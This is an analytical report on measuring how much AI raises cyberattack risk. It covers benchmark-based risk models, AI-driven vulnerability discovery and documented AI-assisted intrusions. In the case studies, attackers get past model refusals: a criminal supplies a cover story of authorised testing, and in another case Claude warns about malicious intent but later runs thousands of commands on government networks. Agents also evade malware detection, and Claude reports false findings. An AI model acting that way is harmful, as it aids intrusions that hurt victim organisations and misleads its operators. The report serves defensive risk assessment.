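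An attack's total chance of success cannot exceed the chance of success at its weakest stage. If AI made every stage certain except moving to other machines, the attack would succeed 65% of the time. Evaluators should therefore find out which stage a benchmark measures, because a perfect score on a stage that already succeeds 90% of the time can raise the total by at most a ninth.

Small gains in *P* matter more to attackers who try often. Murray and colleagues estimate that ten OC3 groups carry out this type of attack and that each makes 200 attempts a year. A group would succeed about 13 times a year if *P* is 6.4% and about 29 times if it is 14.4%. RAND's feasibility score would be 1 in both cases.

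### How solid the baseline is

The baseline loss for this scenario is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The damage per success consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000, since only about 30% of victims pay.

Attackers don't publish their failures, so several of these inputs are informed guesses. Murray and colleagues base their estimate of ten groups on about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with software supplied by a larger gang. They then narrow that number by group size, target, method of extortion and method of entry. Their plausible range is 1 to 40 groups.

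Three methods give different estimates of yearly attempts per group (*A*): 150 from the time an attack takes, 350 from past successes and 400 from the income a group needs. The last two assume that about 10% of attempts succeed (*P*). Errors in *A* and *P* are therefore linked, because a lower success rate would imply more attempts for the same number of known victims.

As a check, Murray and colleagues scale their ransom figure up to all affiliates and get about $600 million a year. A published estimate for 2024 is $813 million. The agreement makes the total more believable but does not confirm the individual stages, because errors in different factors could cancel out.

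### Linking benchmark tasks to attackers

The two benchmarks are Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Murray and colleagues order the tasks by difficulty, using the fastest human team's solve time for Cybench and a ranking made largely by a language model for BountyBench. They then ask experts to imagine an AI model that can solve a given task and every easier one, and to estimate each factor for attackers who have that model.

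Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the method places a model on the scale by adding up the difficulty ranks of the tasks it solved. OpenAI's o3 solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, for a total of 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the method treats o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This credits o3 with easy tasks it failed and leaves out its three hardest successes.

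Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached agreed to take part. The study used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. For each estimate, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. One scenario required 50 estimates per round, so the human experts covered only the ransomware attack on the smaller company.

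For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that such simulated panels could make it practical to repeat risk estimates as threats change.

On the scenario that both panels covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total loss was much larger, in places more than ten times larger. The results for the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the effect of AI.

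### Combining the estimates by simulation

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would ignore how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues instead fit a probability distribution to each estimate. For quantities, they use one with the mean

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. With values of 1, 10 and 40 groups, the mean is 13.5, because the estimate could be too low by much more than it could be too high.

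The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. The results below use 100,000 runs. Using one expert per run keeps that person's estimates together, which matters when someone is pessimistic about every factor.

| Ransomware attack on the smaller company, by OC3 groups | AI of October 2025 | Hardest tasks solved |
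|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Total yearly loss | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

Each entry gives the most likely value from the simulated experts, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The 1.6% is not comparable with the 6.4% baseline, because multiplying many uncertain numbers can give a most common result far below the product of the most likely inputs. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that AI makes attackers worse.

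The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two columns, but the loss within the first column could vary almost 200-fold. The comparison between columns is probably more reliable than either dollar figure, because an error in the number of ransomware groups, for example, would affect both figures.

### What the models found

With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, OC5 espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that the AI could mislead attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. At least part of the decrease is therefore an artefact of the method.

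Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern by attacker level. The largest increase in losses was in OC1 phishing, but the increases didn't shrink steadily from OC1 to OC5. An evaluator can't assume from these results that AI mainly helps amateurs or mainly helps states.

None of the four factors dominated either. The team compared them by the logarithm of each factor's increase. If one factor doubles and another quadruples, the first accounts for a third of the total increase and the second for two-thirds, because log 4 is twice log 2. The number of attempts was never the main cause. The simulated experts thought groups would hold back to avoid the police and lacked the infrastructure for many more attacks.

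According to the summary, AI helps most at the Execution (running malicious code), Impact (such as encrypting files) and Initial Access stages. The detailed results also include Lateral Movement (moving to other machines) and Privilege Escalation (gaining more rights). The pattern varies so much between scenarios that the most relevant scenario is a better guide for a defender than this list.

Murray and colleagues present the OC4 results in charts, without exact values. The smaller electricity company has defences at or just below RAND's SL3, and the larger one is between SL3 and SL4. A successful attack on the larger company would cut power to about a million customers. According to the simulated experts, the AI of 2025 could not help much with the sophisticated exploits such an attack requires, but a model able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could.

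As AI improved, the number of groups attacking the larger electricity company grew faster than the number attacking the smaller one, but successful attacks increased less against the larger company. The ransomware scenarios showed no clear sign that groups would move to bigger targets.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage and finds that leading states may already be able to carry it out. Outside a war, fear of retaliation seems to deter them. If the same is true of smaller attacks, the number of attempts in the OC4 scenarios depends more on politics than on the technical skill that benchmarks measure.

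### Where the estimates are weakest

Two benchmarks stand in for every skill, including some they don't test. Neither includes social engineering, yet the largest increase was in phishing. The estimated chance that a victim pays a ransom depends on Cybench scores, partly because Cybench has cryptography tasks, although negotiating a payment has little to do with cryptography. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of SaferAI's researchers acknowledges that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation. The team is working on adding other evidence, such as cyber range results.

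Benchmarks also stop separating the strongest models once those models solve most of the tasks. When Murray and colleagues wrote, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, but models have since largely solved Cybench.

Some of the simulated experts' reasoning may be out of date for the same reason. They thought that dividing a network into separate parts would stop attackers however capable their AI was, which is why the chance of moving to other machines hardly rises above 70%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, so 71% looks low for a network without a response team.

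The human experts disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. Their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable AI, the case where defenders need them most.

The factors may also affect one another in ways the models leave out. For example, if an attack becomes more profitable, more groups will probably try it. Krys, who co-wrote the SaferAI report, says modelling these links would require even more estimates from the experts. The models also leave out defenders' responses to AI, such as faster patching.

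Murray and colleagues recommend using the models for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. That advice fits the evidence. The models' structure is more useful than their current outputs, because an evaluator can replace any single estimate with a better one and see how much the total changes.

### A proposal for risk thresholds

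A threshold can also be based on a range of possible losses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting thresholds with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that point to it. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but Jackson and colleagues want to use many kinds of evidence and update the result whenever new evidence arrives.

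Suppose that analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model greatly helps amateurs with phishing. A trial then gives a result that would occur 60% of the time if this were true and 10% of the time if it were not. The updated probability is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

The network passes this change on to every variable that depends on it, including the expected loss.

Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one, but they don't propose a number. One possible rule would require extra safeguards if there were at least a 5% chance of yearly losses above $1 billion. SaferAI's ransomware scenario would already have met this condition with the AI of October 2025, because the 95th percentile was $1.7 billion, although the most likely loss was $103 million.

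A rule like this depends on the extreme end of the range, which is the hardest part to estimate. Very uncertain experts could trigger the rule without good reason, and overconfident ones could miss a real danger. The rule should also count only the losses that AI adds, since ransomware groups cause large losses without AI.

Jackson and colleagues also reviewed the thresholds companies now use. One from Magic, which develops AI for coding, comes unusually close to describing an attacker in RAND's terms. Its test is whether a malicious person with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The attacker is one person, as at OC1 and OC2, but has the time and money of an OC3 group.

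### Whether attackers use what AI can do

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that capability tests leave out two parts of risk: whether attackers adopt a tool and how much harm it then does. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them attack many more targets, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

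The main example is phishing. AI could write convincing emails by 2023, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports that year. Another group's phishing count fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down. This suggests that writing emails was not what limited phishers, though they may have been slow to adopt AI.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. Three leading models of 2024 answered at least 90% of them, and 33–55% of the answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate despite these scores, because the chatbots only sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill. Agents that carry out attacks themselves have since weakened that reasoning.

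One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete but reply that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities.

SaferAI's models, which Swanda later helped to develop, address the part of the criticism about harm by estimating the dollar damage from each successful attack and the number of new attackers AI would bring in. The human experts also considered obstacles that no hacking test measures, such as the one-bitcoin deposit that the LockBit ransomware gang required from new affiliates.

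The models don't answer the part about adoption, because Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario has full access to AI and makes full use of it. An evaluator can correct for this roughly. If AI multiplies the losses an attacker causes by *u* and a share *a* of attackers use it, total losses rise by a factor of

1 + *a*(*u* − 1).

If AI doubles the losses caused by each attacker who uses it, and 30% of attackers use it, total losses rise by 30% instead of 100%. The correction assumes users and non-users are otherwise alike. If the most active groups adopt AI first, the increase will be larger.

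## Checking the estimate against vulnerabilities found in real software

A model can score well on benchmarks for reasons that don't carry over to real targets, so an estimate based on benchmark scores needs an outside check, such as the number of flaws the model finds in software that people actually use. A model that matches attackers at a given level should find roughly as many of these flaws as those attackers can.

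RAND rates the feasibility of finding individual zero-days separately from that of having them at scale, so its scores indicate what numbers to expect. The table also includes two other attack vectors relevant to the published records.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
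| Expanding illegitimate access, for example by gaining more rights on a machine | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting an incorrect configuration or security policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A model that finds an occasional zero-day gives its user a capability that RAND already considered likely to work at OC3. RAND considered a large stock of zero-days likely only at OC4 and above. Nevo and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing an attacker who has 2 zero-days with one who has 50. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence can stop the first attacker, but the second may be able to get round them.

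The RAND report describes states that stockpile zero-days through laws or spying. China, for example, requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the product's maker. A model that finds flaws in bulk would be another way to build a stockpile.

A missing record is weaker evidence than a published one because finders, by convention, keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out. Published discoveries therefore lag behind what the newest models can do, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) points out.

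### Four different counts

Headlines about AI and software flaws mix up four counts:

1. A candidate is a model's report that a flaw exists.
2. A confirmed flaw is one that someone has reproduced and judged to affect security.
3. A working exploit uses the flaw to gain access or control on a test machine.
4. A usable exploit does the same against a defended target that the attacker can reach.

If *N* is the number of candidates, *c* the share that prove real, *e* the share of real flaws that yield a working exploit and *u* the share of those exploits that are usable, then

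usable exploits = *N* × *c* × *e* × *u*.

RAND's scores concern the last count, but most published records stop at the second or third.

| Search | Candidates | Confirmed flaws | Working exploits | Tried against a defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects, Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,587 of the 1,752 assessed | No total | No |
| Firefox 150, Mythos Preview | No total | 271 | No total | No |
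| Linux kernel, OpenAI, October 2026 | 2,308 | 1,724 | 948 | No |
| curl, Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | No total | No |
| AISI's own cloud | No total | Several | At least one chain of five steps | Yes, in a staging copy |

### From single finds to thousands

In 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, reported the first unknown vulnerability discovered by an AI model, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Project Zero built the system, Big Sleep, with Google DeepMind. Through most of 2025, reported AI discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 flaws in open-source software.

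The US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which automated systems searched for software flaws and patched them. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 that the organisers had not planted. Even if all 18 had been exploitable, they would have been a modest stock for an attacker.

Project Glasswing sharply increased the number of vulnerabilities found. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high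 or critical rating.

If the assessed flaws are typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are both real and serious. That is far more than 50, but it averages only about four per project, and any one company uses only a limited number of those projects. The partners found more than 10,000 other flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's infrastructure, accounted for 400 of them.

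### What the makers of the software found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published more detail than most. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla's first scan, with Opus 4.6, covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as security bugs, 14 of high severity. Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

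Not all of the 180 high-rated bugs would let an attacker into a computer. Mozilla gives a bug a high rating when it causes certain kinds of crash, usually without building an exploit to see what an attacker could do with it. Firefox's sandbox also means that an attacker generally has to chain several flaws. Mozilla found in its logs that the models had made many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that earlier researchers had used. All of them failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

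Models differ greatly in their ability to turn flaws into exploits. When Anthropic tested two models on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On the benchmark *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview turned 157 of 898 real flaws into working exploits.

### A thousand exploits for Linux

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. OpenAI ran the search in mid-October 2026 with a new cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. Some agents picked out security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach and looked for flaws in it. Others tried to reproduce each flaw on an isolated machine, build an exploit and write a patch. Security researchers reviewed the results before anyone reported them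 to the kernel's maintainers.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the pipeline reproduced 75% of its 2,308 candidates and turned 55% of the reproduced flaws into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also demonstrated 291 flaws that leak information. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per full-control exploit. OpenAI says the agents used at least ten exploitation techniques that were new for Linux.

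Two facts make the 948 exploits less useful to an attacker. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) notes that people were already discussing about a third of the flaws in public. If that share applies to the exploited flaws, about 630 were unknown. All 948 exploits also require an account on the machine, so an outside attacker needs another way in first.

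Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers flaws from every source, concludes that AI is changing both the pace of discovery and the types of flaw found. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and high-risk ones rose from 131 to 350, so the high-risk share grew only from 2.6% to 3.3%. But Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that AI-discovered flaws were more likely to allow remote code execution, which can give an outsider the initial access that the Linux exploits do not provide.

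### AISI's search of its own cloud

AISI came closest to the fourth count when it used several leading models to test the security of its own research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the platform, which had the same defences and monitoring as the live version but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

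The staff tried three methods. In the simplest, a coding agent reviewed the source code. It produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but many of the problems turned out to be minor, impossible to exploit or deliberate design choices. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, which made this the most labour-intensive method even though it was easy to start.

The other two methods were an autonomous agent probing the live environment, and a security researcher directing a model and approving each action. Both found a flaw in how the platform separated users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. One model found the full attack for less than £150.

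RAND scores exploiting such mistakes at only 3, even for OC5, perhaps because a given target may not contain one. AISI's result shows that a security-conscious government body had one. The result is also unusually relevant to insiders at OC3, because a model could supply much of the expertise they lack at a price any employee could afford.

A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agent's activity, but a more advanced one flagged unexpected network traffic and the agent's repeated attempts to take on other identities. An insider using a similar agent might therefore succeed technically and still get caught, depending on which system the employer had bought and whether anyone was checking its alerts.

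### How hard anyone looked

Evaluators can infer little from a count of flaws unless they know how large the search was. Fifty flaws in one program and fifty across 1,000 programs could reflect very different abilities. Evaluators also need to know how often a search found nothing, since a developer may publish only its model's successes.

Tests with known flaws can fill part of this gap. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 old logic bugs, places where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 got the unpatched source code and three runs per bug. It found 11 of the 21 when it reviewed the code as an agent, but none with either of two methods that combined it with traditional bug-hunting tools. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 by code review, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found one.

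These figures help to interpret a search that comes up empty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program contains one such bug, and a model finds 52% of them. If it finds nothing, the chance that the bug is there falls only to

(0.5 × 0.48) / (0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5) ≈ 32%.

In the same test, Mythos 5's score rose from 11 to 20 when the researchers told it which rule the program should follow. An attacker who knows a program well enough to supply such hints could get much more from a model than an amateur could. In separate testing, Anthropic's researchers found new flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler and part of the Linux kernel.

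An attacker would need only part of the human labour that went into the larger searches. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others built the pipeline, sorted reports and managed releases. Much of that work went into fixing flaws, which an attacker can skip. An attacker would still have to decide where to search and build software that can test suspected flaws automatically. Mozilla reports that its pipeline took many rounds of adjustment and works only for its own code.

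The models also had the source code for Firefox, Linux and curl (a program for transferring data). Anyone can download that code, so an attacker would have the same advantage. For a company's private software, an attacker might have only the finished program or a web page to probe, and a record built with source code access would overstate the chance of success.

Finally, reviewers apply different standards. The confirmation rate in Glasswing was 90.6%, while curl's maintainers confirmed only 5 of 45 reported vulnerabilities (11%) in November. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post on the blog of curl's lead developer (daniel.haxx.se), another 36 reports described real bugs with no security impact that the maintainers considered worth counting, so 91% of the reports identified a real problem. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

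### When real findings raise the estimate

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days on Irregular's challenges, which supported a claim about individual zero-days. The Linux run of its variant GPT-6 Cyber raises this test-based estimate, because the results support a claim about zero-days at scale.

At $1,280 each, 50 exploits would cost $64,000. If a third of the flaws are already public, getting 50 unknown ones would take 75 exploits and cost about $96,000, less than a tenth of an OC3 budget. When RAND published its report, zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, so 50 of the cheapest would have cost $500,000. For local Linux flaws, RAND's score of 2 for an OC3 group with a large stock of zero-days now looks too low, if the group can get an equivalent model without safeguards and build a similar pipeline.

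The increase should not apply to the whole row. Fifty flaws in one kernel are less useful than fifty spread across browsers, phones and network equipment, and a single kernel update can fix many flaws at once. RAND gave OC3 a top score for expanding access it already has, so the exploits add little on that vector. Attackers at OC2 have more to gain, because they score only 3 on it and their $10,000 would buy about five unknown flaws at the same price per flaw.

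The most suggestive case at OC1 comes from *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026). Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 websites use the plugin. RAND gives amateurs less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, and the trial of 2025 chatbots gave little reason to raise that estimate. Otto's success is a reason to raise it for lightly checked software, but it is a single case, reporters seldom write about hunts that fail, and Otto reported the flaw instead of attacking a site with it.

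### When real findings lower it

Mythos Preview's scan of curl, by contrast, suggests a lower estimate. The model had succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert tasks, and curl's maintainers expected a long list of flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, which was of low severity (daniel.haxx.se, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

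An evaluator who had used the 73% as the chance of finding a useful zero-day in curl would have to lower it a great deal. The most likely explanation is that people had already checked curl so thoroughly that few serious flaws remained, since the same model found 180 high-severity flaws in Firefox. The lower estimate should therefore apply only to software that has had similar scrutiny, and much of the software an average company runs has had far less.

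curl still had at least one serious flaw, which Anthropic's scanner later helped a researcher find. It lets a malicious server run code on a computer uploading data to it. The report came with a working demonstration, so the flaw passes the third count. Whether it passes the fourth is doubtful, because the victim has to upload a file of about the right size to the attacker's server, the attacker has to predict how the victim's memory is laid out, and the attacker's code has to fit in about 23 bytes. The maintainers rated the flaw high instead of critical because they thought an attempted attack would most likely just crash the program.

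### From defenders' finds to attackers

All of these records come from defenders, so they may be limited evidence about attackers. Defenders want to find every flaw and can take their time searching on a private machine, while an attacker needs only one flaw but has to reach it on someone else's system without being noticed.

The search results carry over well to attackers. With the same model and the same public code, an attacker should find flaws at about the same rate, and can stop at the first good one. The share of exploits that are usable, *u*, does not carry over, and none of the large searches measured it. If *u* were as low as 5% for the Linux exploits, 47 of the 948 would still be usable. If it were 0.1%, there would probably be one or none. Without a figure for *u*, an evaluator can support a claim about finding flaws, but not yet a feasibility score.

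Defenders' discoveries also reduce attackers' stocks of usable vulnerabilities, though slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them in Glasswing. If an attacker had independently found 50 of the 530, about 43 would still have worked on fully updated systems. Many maintainers were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures. The backlog has probably grown since then. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's disclosures passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

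So far, there are few known cases of attackers finding zero-days with AI. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on many targets. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with that plan. The criminals therefore reached the third count but probably failed at the fourth.

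Flaws that already have a patch may be the more urgent concern. Google found that 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026 had been used in attacks, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It attributed the increase to fast use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Attackers can compare a program before and after an update to see what changed, and *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework designed for this.

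Every patch from a programme like Glasswing can therefore help attackers target organisations that are slow to install it. RAND already gives amateurs (OC1) a 3 for exploiting patched flaws and a 1 for zero-days. An evaluator who sees a model find thousands of flaws should reconsider both scores. At OC1, the score for patched flaws may need to rise first, because attackers can exploit flaws that defenders have already found.

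## Checking the estimate against attacks that have happened

Large searches for software flaws leave out the last stage of an attack, using a flaw against an organisation that is trying to keep the attacker out. In a real attack, the target makes mistakes, its defenders can respond, and someone loses data or money. A real attack also shows that an attacker chose to use AI, which no capability test can establish.

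In other ways, an attack is weaker evidence than a test. Nobody repeats it without AI for comparison, and most similar attempts that failed stay unknown. A single case can therefore show that something is possible, but not how often it works.

To check an estimate against a real attack, an evaluator needs to know both the attacker's level without AI and the level at which the operation performed. Investigators have often inferred the first from the second, which hides any uplift. For example, they would rate an amateur whose agent works at a professional level as OC2 on both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". The best cases therefore include separate evidence about the attacker, such as the instructions they gave the agent.

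### Two campaigns from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code in a data extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, collected logins, disguised malware and helped decide which data to steal. It also used the victims' financial records to set ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The criminal gave the agent a list of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing.

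Accounts of the criminal's skill differ. Jackson and colleagues describe someone "with limited technical skills", which suggests OC1. But the list of methods covered attacks on company login systems and a checklist for new networks, which points to some experience. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who cited the case as an example of one sophisticated actor doing the work of a team, so OC2 seems more likely.

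The campaign as a whole had the output of an OC3 team. If the criminal worked full time, each victim took about 10 hours of human work (167 hours / 17 victims). But RAND rates single operations, and the criminal found these victims through broad scans, so each intrusion looks like an opportunistic OC2 operation. AI seems to have increased the number of such operations without raising any of them to OC3.

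The second campaign was discovered in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a well-resourced Chinese state group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from finding flaws to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

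If people do only 10–20% of the work, a team can do five to ten times as much. Ten people could then do the tactical work of 50 to 100, close to the head count at OC4. The true gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported logins that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, and people had to check its claims.

The estimate for a state group would start at OC4, but this operation looks closer to OC3. It relied mostly on open-source tools, and if "a handful" means five, only about 17% of the targets had a confirmed intrusion. The group may have wanted easy access to many targets more than reliable access to one. The starting level is also uncertain because, according to Sharma's *The First AI-Powered Cyberattack*, no government or independent researcher had publicly confirmed the attribution.

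### The best-documented cases of 2026

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from the beginner whose agents breached 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of his agent sessions. His prompts were often vague, and Claude filled in the rest by researching exposed services, writing exploit code and collecting logins. Fadilpašić reports that the logs also revealed his identity and his location in Addis Ababa. He started at OC1 and his agents did technical work typical of OC2, but his operational security was still amateur.

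A larger breach hit nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that hackers stole 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. According to research quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later ran thousands of commands on government networks.

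The starting level is uncertain because accounts differ on how many people took part. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* describes a single operator, which suggests OC2 at most, while Live Science describes a small group. The agencies' defences also matter. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* cites outdated security practices as a significant factor, so the same attacker might have been much less successful against RAND's average technology company.

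Anthropic's 2026 report adds several cases from its own users. A lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. The hacktivist used Claude to help develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. RAND gives an OC2 attacker only a 20–40% chance with a zero-day. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, so other people paid for the AI. An attacker who does this can use more AI than a level's budget limit would cover.

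Another group ran AI agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic identifies two students among several operators, one of whom had been an intern at a security company, whereas CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the work to two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic's account makes OC2 or OC3 a better starting level than OC1. Most of the findings are unconfirmed, although the group confirmed several flaws in one security product in its own laboratory.

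At the upper end, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Tests on undefended networks can't reveal this kind of adaptation. The group probably started at OC4 and stayed there, with AI making its work faster and cheaper.

| Attacker | Likely level without AI | Level of the operation | Main doubt |
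|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist, 17 organisations | OC1 or OC2 | OC2 per victim | The criminal's skill |
| GTG-1002, about 30 targets | OC4 | About OC3 | Attribution |
| Mexican government breach | OC2 | OC2 or OC3 | Number of people, weak defences |
| Beginner, 14 companies | OC1 | OC2 in technique, OC1 in concealment | How well the companies were protected |
| Hacktivist, 42 targets | OC1 or OC2 | OC2 or OC3 | The hacktivist's skill |
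| Group with two undergraduates | OC2 or OC3 | About OC3 | How many zero-days were real |
| Russian espionage | OC4 | OC4 | Whether AI changed the results or only the cost |

These levels are judgements, because nobody has published the attackers' budgets or working hours. Only the beginner's case clearly shows a step up, from OC1 to some of the technical work of OC2. This agrees with the uplift evidence from RAND's agent tests. Three cases may involve a step from OC2 to OC3, but this hasn't been proven for any of them.

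Anthropic argues that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between criminals and states. This is a fair claim about labour and tools, but it is too strong when applied to RAND's scale, because none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique, and AI did not give any of the smaller attackers a state's legal protection or the access a state has built up over decades.

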